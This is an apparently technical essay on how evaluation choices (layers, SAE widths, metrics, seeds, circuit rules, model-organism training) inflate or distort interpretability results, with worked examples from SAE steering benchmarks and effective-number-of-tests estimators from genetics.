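Suppose a researcher wants to report how well SAE features steer Gemma-2-2B. She could choose among 26 layers, five SAE widths (the three from SAEBench plus 131,000 and a million features from Gemma Scope), the six sparsity levels from the grid of 90, and AxBench's 14 steering factors, which set the coefficient. Suppose she also considers four instruction templates and four ways of computing the score: the harmonic mean for each response, the harmonic mean of the average ratings, the concept rating alone, and the share of concepts on which SAEs beat a baseline.

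| Choice | Options | Configurations so far | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 26 | 26 | 4.7 |
| Dictionary width | 5 | 130 | 7.0 |
| Sparsity level | 6 | 780 | 9.6 |
| Steering coefficient | 14 | 10,920 | 13.4 |
| Prompt template | 4 | 43,680 | 15.4 |
| Metric variant | 4 | 174,720 | 17.4 |

The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the count, in bits, or the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out one configuration. Halving the number of configurations removes one bit, so even large disagreements about which options to include change this figure modestly. Using the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B instead of 26 would give 282,240 configurations, or 18.1 bits.

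The menu is illustrative and omits several choices that researchers face. Adding the five architectures from the grid would bring it to 873,600 configurations. A researcher could also add the feature's direction or clamp the feature, use a different judge, or rerun with another random seed. She could apply exclusions, such as dropping concepts with vague descriptions, or change the baseline, since SAEs look better against a weak baseline than a strong one.

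The largest choice missing from this count is feature selection. Picking one feature from a dictionary of about 16,000 offers roughly 14 bits of choice for a single concept, nearly as much as all the other choices combined. Most of those features have nothing to do with the concept, so far fewer are defensible candidates, perhaps a handful. But the researcher makes this choice again for every concept, and a selection rule can work well or badly for hundreds of concepts at once.

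Some combinations on the menu are not defensible. With an L0 of 820 in a dictionary of about 4,000 features, about one feature in five is active on any given token, and few reviewers would call that sparse. This pair of settings accounts for 5,824 configurations, or 3% of the menu. Limiting L0 to values below 200, the range most researchers use, would remove half of the menu.

Early layers are harder to judge. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that features in the first half of both Gemma models mostly reflect the words the model has just read and have little effect on the words it produces. This is a reason not to steer there, but a reviewer would probably accept layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, which is in the first half, because it was the better of the two layers that Wu and colleagues tried on that model.

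How she settles each choice reduces the number of configurations much more. If she tunes the coefficient on held-out instructions, its 14 options no longer count and 12,480 configurations remain. If she also chooses the metric by argument before seeing results, 3,120 remain. If she also takes the layer and width from earlier work on other data, she uses the score to choose only among six sparsity levels and four templates, which leaves 24 configurations, or 4.6 bits. The same published score could therefore have been selected from 24 configurations or from 174,720, and readers can't tell which from a methods section that lists only the final settings.

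### The dispute over AxBench

Wu and colleagues concluded in 2025 that SAEs trail even simple baselines. On the steering scale from 0 to 2, prompting the model to mention the concept averaged 0.894 over the four sites. LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights, averaged 0.615. ReFT-r1, their own method for learning a direction from labelled examples, scored 0.543. A direction computed by subtracting the average activations on texts without the concept from those on texts with it scored 0.239, and SAEs scored 0.165.

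To give SAEs a better chance, they had also tried a variant that used labelled training examples to pick the feature that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. This raised the area under the ROC curve (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) for detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve, scoring 0.157. They also acknowledged that the low scores partly reflect the poor quality of the automatic feature descriptions.

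Arad and colleagues argued that the problem was picking features by what activates them, and proposed an output score instead. They amplified one feature on a neutral phrase, "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the model became to produce the words that the feature's direction favours. The score needs no labelled examples or judge ratings. They then dropped features with low output scores from the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B.

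| Steering with SAEs | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the result as a two- to threefold improvement in steering, but a good part of it appears before they remove any features. At layer 31, the score rises from 0.140 to 0.387 without a filter and to 0.470 with the strictest one, so other differences in the setup account for three quarters of the gain. At layer 20, they account for a little under a third. Compared with the paper's own unfiltered scores, the filter improves steering by a factor of 1.2 at layer 31 and 1.9 at layer 20.

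They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the higher starting point. The way they combine the ratings may also explain it. They average each rating over the five test instructions and then take the harmonic mean, whereas Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean for each response and then average. If one response is rated 2, 2 and 0 and another 0, 2 and 2, each has a harmonic mean of 0, so the average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 2 and 1, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. For the same ratings, averaging first can never give a lower score.

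The filter also changes the test items, because removing a feature removes its concept, and the remaining concepts may be easier for every method. The comparison with LoRA or ReFT-r1 would be fairer if those methods had been scored on the same reduced set. Arad and colleagues show every threshold they tried, so readers can see that the strictest one gave the best score and that scores at layer 20 don't rise steadily as the threshold gets stricter.

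Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offered what they call a partial rebuttal. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity predicted the tag. They discarded tags that appeared fewer than 50 times, filtered by output score and kept the 50 best matches. The tags were both the feature labels and the concepts the model had to write about.

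| Choice | Wu and colleagues | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of Gemma-2-9B | 20 and 31 | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Labels | Automatic descriptions | Automatic descriptions | Stack Exchange tags |
| Concepts | 500 descriptions per layer | Those whose features pass the filter | The matched tags |
| Feature selection | The feature the description came from | The same, with an output-score filter | Best match to a tag, with an output-score filter |
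| SAE sparsity | Higher L0 | As in AxBench | L0 of about 10 |
| Intervention | Add the direction | Raise the feature's strength, then decode | Clamp the feature |
| Strengths | 14, relative to the feature's maximum | 14, relative to the strongest feature in the prompt | 20 fixed values, from 100 to 575 |
| Instructions per concept | 10 | 10, newly drawn | 20 |
| Choice of strength | Best on five, scored on the other five | Same split, different criterion | Repeated cross-validation |
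| Judge | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o in one passage, GPT-4o-mini in another |
| Combining ratings | For each response | After averaging | For each response |

In the cross-validation, Jørgensen and Hansen split the 20 instructions into four parts, chose the steering strength on three of them, scored it on the fourth, and repeated this with new splits. Steering with their features came close to the LoRA score from AxBench on several forums, but it still scored below prompting.

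They developed the method on layer 32 and seven forums, and kept layer 17 and four forums (chemistry, cooking, computer science and politics) out of the tuning. Of the 22 combinations of layer and forum, 15 were not used for tuning, and four of those combined a new layer with a new forum. Performance on those 15 is therefore much better evidence than performance on the seven they tuned on. They adjusted the settings by hand over "a few iterations", so the exact number of tries is unknown. According to an appendix, a simpler matching score worked poorly at first but did well in a later run, which they attribute to having raised the minimum number of tag occurrences from 20 to 50. They also report failing to steer a Llama model well.

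Clamping is unlikely to have produced the improvement, since Wu and colleagues had tested it on their own concepts and found it worse than addition (0.088 against 0.165). Jørgensen and Hansen also scored 100 random features under the features' original Neuronpedia descriptions and got results largely in line with AxBench, which suggests that the new strengths, instructions and cross-validation made little difference on their own. High sparsity didn't seem to matter much either.

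This leaves the features, the labels and the concepts. Features selected by the new procedure steered better than random ones even under their old Neuronpedia descriptions, so selection probably explains some of the improvement. The new concepts were also easier. Prompting scored higher on tags such as "baseball" than on Neuronpedia's wordier descriptions, and LoRA might well have done so too. LoRA's score comes from the old concepts, so "on par with LoRA" compares results from two different tests.

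Prompting still performs best in all three papers. The claim that SAEs also perform clearly worse than finetuning and than other ways of changing activations is less secure, because it depends on a feature-selection rule that other researchers could reasonably replace.

### Two disagreements about the protocol

Wu and colleagues write that AxBench selects the steering factor "independently for every concept", and they plot the distribution of the best factors for each method, which would make no sense with a single shared factor. Jørgensen and Hansen's rebuttal says that AxBench applies one factor to all features, and it presents choosing a separate strength for each as an improvement. Unless the released code differs from the AxBench paper, this description is wrong, and choosing strengths individually can't explain the rebuttal's better scores.

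The other disagreement is within the AxBench paper, over how to combine token scores into one score per passage. Wu and colleagues take the maximum when they define the detection task, and they refer back to this rule when describing how they select SAE features and run two of the baselines. But when they report the results, they write that they take the mean.

Max and mean pooling can rank passages in opposite orders. Suppose a feature has a strength of 9 on one token of a 90-token passage and 0 on the rest, and a strength of 0.2 on every token of another passage. The first passage scores higher under max pooling (9 against 0.2) but lower under mean pooling (0.1 against 0.2). AUROC depends only on how a method ranks the passages, so the pooling rule could change the published detection scores, particularly for SAEs, whose features are designed to be active on few tokens.

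Readers can't determine from the paper's text which rule produced those scores, though they should be able to from the code. Anyone who rebuilds the benchmark from the text alone has to pick one of two rules, which adds a choice to a protocol that looked complete.

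## How far do scores move when the choices change?

A choice that never changes the score doesn't give the researcher another chance at a lucky result. If four prompt templates always lead to the same score, they quadruple the nominal number of tries but not the effective number. Researchers therefore need to know how much the score moves when they change one choice and hold the others fixed.

A score can move for two reasons. Suppose a researcher evaluates option c several times, and write the score of run r as

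y = q + b_c + e_r

where q is the average over all options, b_c is the lasting effect of this option and e_r is the random noise in this run. Averaging R runs divides the variance of the noise by R but leaves b_c unchanged. Random seeds and random draws of example passages contribute to e. The number of features to delete, or the rule for scoring a circuit, contributes to b.

Choosing among seeds and choosing among settings can both raise a published score. If a researcher runs five seeds and reports the best, the score is inflated by best-of-K exaggeration. If she picks a setting that gives every method a higher score, her result will hold up on a rerun and on fresh items, so there is no adaptive overfitting. But comparing it with a rival's result from a different setting will be unfair, and more runs won't correct that.

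### Autointerpretability scores

Van der Ben and colleagues measured these effects for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, the four metrics they compare. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B, aimed for about 250 features per experiment, and varied one part of the pipeline at a time:

- **Corpus:** the Pile (the text on which they or others had trained the SAEs), C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code.
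- **Draw:** five random sets of ten passages, taken from the 100 on which the feature was most active.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini as the model that writes the description.
- **Paraphrase:** the original description or one of three rewordings.

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. For each part of the pipeline, they calculated the intraclass correlation

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

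where σ²_between is the variance of the stable differences between features, and σ²_within is the variance of a single feature's score as the option changes. If every feature keeps its score under all options, the ICC is 1. If a feature's score under one option says nothing about its score under another, the ICC is 0, and estimates can then fall slightly below zero. Van der Ben and colleagues call values under 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good.

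| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B. Rewording a description changes simulation and detection scores little, so a researcher gains little by trying three paraphrases instead of one. The draw of passages has a much larger effect. A feature's simulation or purity score on one set of passages does not predict its score on another.

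Fuzzing looks sensitive even to rewording, but the ICC may overstate this. On Pythia-160M, the average fuzzing score stayed between 0.53 and 0.57 in every condition, close to the chance level of 0.5. If features' scores barely differ, σ²_between is small, and a little noise can produce a low ICC.

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the sources of variation by modelling each score as an overall mean plus separate random contributions from the feature, the pipeline choices and the SAE architecture, and estimating the variance of each contribution. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw accounts for 59% of the variance and the architecture for under 7% in the main text, but the appendix gives conflicting figures of 50% and 2%. In both sets of figures, the draw matters far more than the architecture, although these scores are often meant to compare architectures. The architecture's share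 is largest for detection on Apertus-8B, at 11% in the main text and 15% in the appendix.

Van der Ben and colleagues call these percentages approximate because they didn't test every combination of choices. Each share also depends on which options they included. For example, replacing GitHub code with another collection of web text would probably have reduced the share for the corpus. In the appendix, the shares for corpus, draw, explainer, paraphrase and architecture add up to about 100%, so they seem to leave out the stable differences between features.

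The draw also changed the average score over all features. On Pythia-160M, the five average simulation scores were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. If the draw had affected each feature independently, most of the effects would have cancelled out over 239 features, and the averages would have differed by only about 0.02. Something common to all the features in a draw must have moved their scores together.

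One feature's five descriptions were nearly identical, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score stayed at 0.65. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the passages used for scoring. Scoring more features wouldn't remove noise that all features share, but making more draws would. A researcher who made all five draws and published the best would report 0.52, although the average is 0.19.

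The rule for picking passages may matter even more than the choice of corpus. The comparison of corpora used each feature's ten most active passages rather than a random ten from the top 100, and the average simulation score on the Pile was 0.71. If the two experiments were otherwise alike, this rule changed the average by about 0.5, compared with 0.14 across the four corpora.

A metric can have a low ICC across corpora without being faulty. A feature for Python syntax should behave differently on source code and encyclopedia articles, and van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that corpus effects may be real differences between features. They add that reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. The ten best features on one corpus overlapped with the ten best on the other only 0.68 times as much as expected by chance. But changing the corpus also changes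 the passages, so at least part of this disagreement is probably the same noise that appeared between draws.

Average scores can stay stable while scores for single features change a lot. The two explainers gave nearly equal average simulation scores on Pythia-160M (0.740 and 0.753), but the ICC was only 0.57. A researcher who reports the average gains almost nothing by trying both explainers. If she steers with the ten highest-scoring features, the explainer affects which ten she gets. So the choice of explainer can add very little to the effective number of tries for one reported result and a lot for another.

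### Rerunning a metric and retraining an SAE

Researchers who propose a new SAE design often claim a small improvement, which they can detect only if the metric has little noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran six SAEBench evaluations five times each on one SAE with about 65,000 features, changing only the random seed, so all the variation in scores came from the evaluations.

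If s is the standard deviation of a score over these runs, the difference between two single-run scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Because s is estimated from only five runs, Chanin multiplies this by 2.78, the 95% cut-off of the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, instead of the usual 1.96. The minimum reliable difference is then 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
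|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, share of the test called "cause" | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
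| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For targeted probe perturbation with 50 deleted features, two SAEs' scores have to differ by almost as much as the average score for a single run of each to distinguish them. By Chanin's formula, averaging three runs per SAE lowers the threshold to about 2.3s, and averaging five lowers it to about 1.5s. (Chanin's text gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from the formula.) For spurious correlation removal with 500 deleted features, the threshold would fall from 0.086 to 0.050 with three runs and 0.032 with five.

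Even a difference above the threshold may be due to chance, because rerunning a metric doesn't account for variation from the choice of datasets or from the SAE's training. Chanin tested the effect of training separately, with four variants of the Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested sub-dictionaries each training step sampled, from one to four. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds, scored each run at nine checkpoints, and divided the variance of every score into differences between variants, seeds and checkpoints.

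The variants accounted for more than 20% of the variance in only seven of the 34 scores. In simulations of pure noise, they exceeded that threshold less than once in a thousand trials. Four of the seven scores are among the suite's basic measures, such as reconstruction error and the share of features that are ever active. The others were sae-probes with one feature, sae-probes with five features, and the RAVEL score for leaving related facts alone. For sparse probing with one feature, the variant accounted for 5% of the variance and the training seed for 71%, so comparing variants on this metric after training each one once mostly measures differences between seeds.

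A metric may fail to separate the variants because they are equally good at what it measures, so the failure doesn't prove that the metric is bad. The variants do differ in reconstruction error, since their order was the same for all three seeds, but that needn't make them differ in probing or steering.

On nine of the 34 scores, a different variant was best for each of the three training seeds. If the best of the four variants were random for each seed, this would happen 37.5% of the time, or on about 13 of the 34 scores, so Chanin treats the nine as an illustration rather than separate evidence. On another nine scores, the same variant was best for all three seeds. Chance would produce only about two such scores, so some of the metrics do seem to detect real differences between the variants.

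### Why sae-probes does better

The sae-probes metric is a later variant of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. If each dataset contributed equal and independent noise, the extra datasets would reduce the noise in the average by a factor of √(113/5) ≈ 4.8. The metric also uses cross-validation to choose how strongly to penalise large weights in the classifier, so the result depends less on one arbitrary setting.

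With one feature, the standard deviation fell from 0.009 to 0.001 on the main SAE, but on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.003 for both versions. The advantage of sae-probes was clearer when Chanin compared four SAEs that differed widely in architecture and sparsity. The spread between SAEs was 5.4 to 6.6 times the fluctuation between checkpoints for sae-probes, compared with 2.8 to 4.2 times for ordinary sparse probing. Because the two versions differ in both datasets and penalty, we can't tell how much each change contributes.

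Using more datasets also removes a degree of freedom. Dropping one dataset can noticeably change an average over five, but it has little effect on an average over 113. Spurious correlation removal has only two datasets. In Chanin's checks, an SAE with about 16,000 features scored 0.287 on the full version with ten deleted features and 0.208 on a lower-compute version with a single dataset. The difference of 0.079 is more than twice the minimum reliable difference for that SAE.

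### Settings that reverse a ranking

The number of deleted features systematically affects the spurious correlation removal score. On the same SAE, the score doubles from 0.174 with ten deleted features to 0.351 with 500. This would mislead nobody if all researchers deleted the same number of features and the choice of number didn't change the ranking.

The number of deleted features can change how the benchmark ranks SAEs. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from known features, which made it possible to measure how closely each SAE had recovered those features. The rank correlation between benchmark score and recovery was +0.65 with ten deleted features and −0.64 with 500. A researcher who deletes 500 features will therefore tend to prefer the worse SAE, and extra runs will only make her more confident in it. Even with ten deleted features, a perfect SAE built from the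 true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

Settings inside the evaluation can also matter, even ones too small for most methods sections to mention. Spurious correlation removal trains its own probe, normally on batches of 16 examples. In a check that also included the perfect SAE and three deliberately broken ones, the correlation between scores and true quality was 0.79 at this default and 0.54 with batches of 64.

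The metrics also disagree more when the SAEs are similar. The average rank correlation between pairs of informative metrics was 0.44 across the four very different SAEs, but 0.08 across the four Matryoshka variants. These figures are rough because each comparison has only four SAEs, but they suggest that the choice of metric gives a researcher the most freedom when she is comparing close variants.

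The SAE's own settings can also have large effects on scores. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment with TopK SAEs, which keep only the K strongest features for each input. On synthetic data with 128 known features, these SAEs recovered 98.4% of the features at K = 20 and 23.4% at K = 50. The drop may differ in size for language models, whose true features are unknown, but it is a reason to doubt conclusions about an architecture tested at only one sparsity level.

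### When the circuit changes but the computation doesn't

In circuit discovery, the result is a set of connections in a network. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat this set as a statistical estimate, and they separate its sensitivity to resampled data from its sensitivity to the method. The estimate starts from an importance score for each connection e:

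S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, M_e(x′)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

Here x is a normal input, x′ is an altered version of it, M_e is the signal the connection carries, and Y measures the model's output. The researcher runs the model on x, swaps in the signal from x′ at one connection, and records how much the output changes. She then averages S over many inputs and applies a selection rule, such as a threshold, to decide which connections belong to the circuit.

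Méloux and colleagues reran this process on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on tasks such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. In other experiments they paraphrased the prompts, altered the inputs in different ways, and replaced the mean with the median. They calculated exact importance scores for one task on GPT-2 small, and these already varied widely between inputs. Faster approximations added more noise, and the resulting circuits were unstable under nearly every kind of change.

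The selection rule makes small changes in score look large, because a connection just above the threshold disappears if its average score falls slightly. Méloux and colleagues compare circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 60 have an index of 60/140, or 0.43.

Two circuits can differ in their connections and still compute the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task in which the model sees A B C D … A B C and has to produce D. They used tokens from four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, plus a mixed control group. With five Pythia models and three repetitions per condition, they obtained 75 circuits.

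The circuits for different frequency bands had different connections, and rare tokens led to larger circuits. But connections found for one band also improved performance on the others, and in all models with more than 70 million parameters, the core that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also found different connections that did the same job. Differences between the circuit diagrams are therefore weak evidence that the model copies rare and common tokens by different mechanisms.

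To check that their method could have found separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. After direct tests confirmed that the rules used different components, the method detected the difference. On the copying task, it could reliably detect an advantage for a circuit's own band only if that advantage was at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. They didn't look for specialisation between token positions or between features inside a component.

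These results fit with those of Méloux and colleagues, though the two teams used different discovery methods and mostly different tasks. Circuit diagrams are unstable, but in the copying task most of that instability didn't affect what the circuits do. Running several searches of this kind may add little to a researcher's effective number of tries if she reports how accurately a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, but every search can give her a new result to choose from if she reports which connections are in the circuit.

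The rule for evaluating a circuit had a much larger effect on accuracy. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections that the search selected, while source-level evaluation keeps all of a component's outgoing connections if the search selected any of them. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments, source-level evaluation raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Because the gain comes from keeping connections that the search rejected, averaging over more searches wouldn't remove it.

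### The choice of test model

Some interpretability evaluations use model organisms, which are language models that researchers have trained to show a certain behaviour. Because the researchers know what the behaviour is, they can check whether a method finds it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Model Organism Lottery* how much a method's score depends on how the behaviour was trained in.

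They built 61 such models from two small language models, using seven training methods and three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. On held-out prompts, nearly all came within six percentage points of a reference model's rate. Without this adjustment, a high score might only have meant that the quirk was more obvious.

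Scores for all four interpretability techniques still varied substantially with the training method. Quirks were often harder to find when the team had mixed the relevant examples into the model's original training data, and much harder when one model had learned the behaviour from another's answers. Apart from these patterns, no training method was consistently easy or hard across quirks, techniques and base models. A benchmark with only one kind of model organism can therefore make a technique look strong or weak largely because of how the models were trained, and repeating the test on the same models won't reveal this.

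Szablewski and colleagues also select by score when they summarise their results, reporting the highest score over two layers for one technique and over three for the others. If the layers were equally good and their errors independent, this would exaggerate a score by 0.56 standard errors with two layers and 0.85 with three. The real figures are probably lower, because scores from neighbouring layers tend to be correlated. They treated all the models the same way, so the selection should distort comparisons between training methods less than it distorts the scores themselves.

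The table below shows the measured effect of each choice and whether averaging over repeated runs would remove it. The figures use different scales, so they aren't directly comparable.

| Choice | Measured effect | Does averaging remove it? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of example passages | Average simulation score from −0.12 to 0.52 over five draws | Yes, over draws | van der Ben and colleagues |
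| Text corpus | Average simulation score from 0.57 to 0.71 over four corpora | Only partly | van der Ben and colleagues |
| Explainer model | Average simulation score of 0.740 or 0.753, with an ICC of 0.57 | Only partly | van der Ben and colleagues |
| Wording of the description | Average simulation score from 0.63 to 0.67, with an ICC of 0.86 | Only partly | van der Ben and colleagues |
| Seed of the metric | Minimum reliable difference from 0.004 to 0.086 | Yes, over seeds | Chanin |
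| Training seed of the SAE | 71% of the variance in sparse probing with one feature | Yes, over training runs | Chanin |
| Number of deleted features | Correlation with true quality from +0.65 to −0.64 | No | Chanin |
| Number of active features in a TopK SAE | Recovery of known features from 98.4% to 23.4% | No | Lamsiyah and colleagues |
| Data used to find a circuit | Unstable sets of connections | Partly, with more data | Méloux and colleagues |
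| Rule for evaluating a circuit | Up to 85 percentage points of accuracy | No | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
| Training method of the model organism | Substantial differences at similar strength of behaviour | No | Szablewski and colleagues |

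## How many independent tries are the correlated choices worth?

When a researcher settles most of her choices without looking at the reported score, the steering menu shrinks from 174,720 configurations to 24 (six sparsity levels times four prompt templates). She scores all 24 on the same test items. If the suite happens to contain many easy concepts, all 24 scores come out too high together, and choosing the best one adds little further inflation. Neighbouring layers and steering coefficients also give correlated scores, because switching between them changes the model's answers only slightly, so they succeed and fail on mostly the same items.

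### Which correlation matters

The score of configuration c is y_c = μ_c + e_c, where μ_c is the score it would get on unlimited fresh items and e_c is the error due to the particular items and seeds in the test suite. Two configurations count as nearly one try if their errors rise and fall together whenever the researcher draws a new suite.

Choices can have similar true scores without having correlated errors. Two templates may both have a true score of 0.60 yet pass unrelated sets of items. Their errors are then independent, so running both and keeping the higher score gives the researcher a full second try. Another template may score 0.10 higher than the original on every suite. Its errors correlate almost perfectly with the original's, so a researcher who switches to it gets a real improvement, and hardly any of the gain is due to chance.

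Correlations in published papers usually reflect both noise and true differences between the things being compared. For example, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.30 between interpretability and steering scores across 90 SAEs, so their result partly reflects true differences between the SAEs.

If the score is an average over independent items, the researcher can estimate the correlation between two configurations' errors from results she already has. Let x_ci be the score of configuration c on item i, and n the number of items. The covariance between the errors of configurations c and d is Cov(x_ci, x_di)/n. Each error variance is also divided by n, so n cancels and the errors have the same correlation as the item scores. For a metric such as F1, which is not a simple average, she can draw items with replacement and recompute all 24 configurations' scores on the same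 draw. After 1,000 draws, she can correlate the scores across draws. If the suite has several instructions per concept, she should draw whole concepts, because answers about the same concept are not independent.

Resampling items misses the noise from random seeds, which the researcher can measure only by rerunning the pipeline. If every configuration has its own seed, this noise is independent across configurations and lowers the correlation between their errors. Suppose the errors from the items correlate at 0.9 and seed noise makes up a ninth of the total variance. The total errors then correlate at 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8.

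The example in this section assumes a correlation of 0.8 between every pair of the 24 configurations. On a suite of 600 pass-or-fail items with a pass rate of 60%, any two configurations would then give different results on about 58 items, compared with 288 if their errors were independent. In a real grid the correlations would vary, and adjacent sparsity levels would probably correlate more than distant ones.

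### The best of 24 correlated scores

Suppose that all 24 configurations have the same true score. Measured in standard errors, the error of configuration c is

e_c = √0.8 × z₀ + √0.2 × z_c

where z₀ is a shared draw from a standard normal distribution and z_c is an independent draw for each configuration. The researcher picks the configuration with the highest z_c. The shared part is the same for all of them, so it can't affect her choice, and over many suites it averages zero.

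The expected maximum of 24 independent draws is 1.95, so the best score is on average 1.95 × √0.2 = 0.87 standard errors too high. With a standard error of 0.02, that is 0.017, compared with 0.039 for 24 independent tries. The 24 correlated tries are therefore worth about three independent ones, since the best score would be 0.85 standard errors too high with three independent tries and 1.03 with four.

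The effective number of independent tries grows much more slowly than the number of configurations. If the errors of all 174,720 configurations on the full menu correlated at 0.8, the best score would be about 2.0 standard errors too high, the same as for the best of 28 independent tries. Errors from distant layers probably correlate less, so the effective number for such a menu would be higher.

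### The estimators from genetics

Geneticists faced the same problem when they began testing hundreds of thousands of genetic markers for a link to a disease. People tend to inherit neighbouring markers together, so the tests overlap. The aim is usually to hold the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive among all the tests, at a level α such as 5%. With m independent tests, each test needs the stricter level α' = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m). Solving this for m gives the definition of the effective number of tests:

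M_eff = log(1 − α) / log(1 − α')

Here α' is the per-test significance level that holds the family-wise error rate at α when the tests are correlated. A researcher can find it by permutation, shuffling the labels so that no real association remains, running all the tests, and recording the smallest p-value. After many shuffles, α' for α = 0.05 is the 5th percentile of the recorded p-values.

In *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction*, Sugiyama, Llinares López and colleagues (2014) used 1,000 shuffles in a search for molecular structures that are more common in one class of molecules than in another. Their tests overlap heavily because a molecule that contains a structure also contains all its parts, and the effective number of tests was below the nominal number in every dataset.

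They also excluded tests that could never reach significance. The same idea applies to a search through SAE features. Suppose a researcher has ten passages about a concept and ten about other things, and tests whether each feature is active more often on the first ten. A feature that is active on only three passages gets a one-sided p-value of 0.105 even if all three are about the concept. It can't produce a false positive at the 5% level, so it doesn't count as a try.

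If the researcher with 24 configurations tests each one for an improvement over 0.60, numerical integration gives a per-test threshold of α' ≈ 0.84% for an overall false-positive rate of 5%, so M_eff is about 6. With two-sided tests, M_eff is about 7.

Permutation took a lot of computation for large genetic datasets, so geneticists devised shortcuts based on the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_m of the correlation matrix. These sum to m, the number of tests. Every eigenvalue is 1 if the tests are independent, and if they are identical, one eigenvalue is m and the rest are 0. The 24 configurations have one eigenvalue of 1 + 23 × 0.8 = 19.4 and 23 eigenvalues of 0.2. *Is the familywise error rate in genomics controlled by methods based on …* (Halle, Djurovic and colleagues, 2018) sets out the main formulas.

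| Method | Formula for M_eff | For the 24 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Cheverud and Nyholt | 1 + (m − 1)(1 − Var(λ)/m) | 1 + 23 × (1 − 15.36/24) = 9.3 |
| Galwey | (Σ√λᵢ)² / Σλᵢ | (4.40 + 23 × 0.447)² / 24 = 9.0 |
| Li and Ji | Σ f(λᵢ), where f(x) is the fractional part of x, plus 1 if x ≥ 1 | 1.4 + 23 × 0.2 = 6.0 |
| Gao and colleagues | The number of largest eigenvalues needed to reach 99.5% of the total | 24 |

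Cheverud and Nyholt use the variance of the eigenvalues to interpolate between full independence and full dependence. Li and Ji's estimate drops by one whenever a large eigenvalue passes a whole number, so a tiny change in the correlations can turn 6 into 5. The method of Gao and colleagues gives no reduction here, because 23 of the 24 eigenvalues make up only 99.2% of the total, which is below its cutoff.

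Halle and colleagues tested whether these estimates hold the family-wise error rate at 5%. They used a block of 1,000 real markers from a study of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, for which numerical integration gave an effective number of 702. They also used artificial correlation matrices, including one in which neighbouring tests correlate at 0.9, tests two steps apart at 0.81, and so on. The layers of a language model might correlate in roughly this way.

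| Method | M_eff, real markers | Error rate, real markers | Error rate, neighbours correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheverud and Nyholt | 994 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Order 2 (Halle and colleagues' own) | 986 | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Gao and colleagues | 615 | 5.7% | 3.4% |
| Li and Ji | 424 | 7.8% | 8.0% |
| Galwey | 397 | 8.3% | 7.2% |

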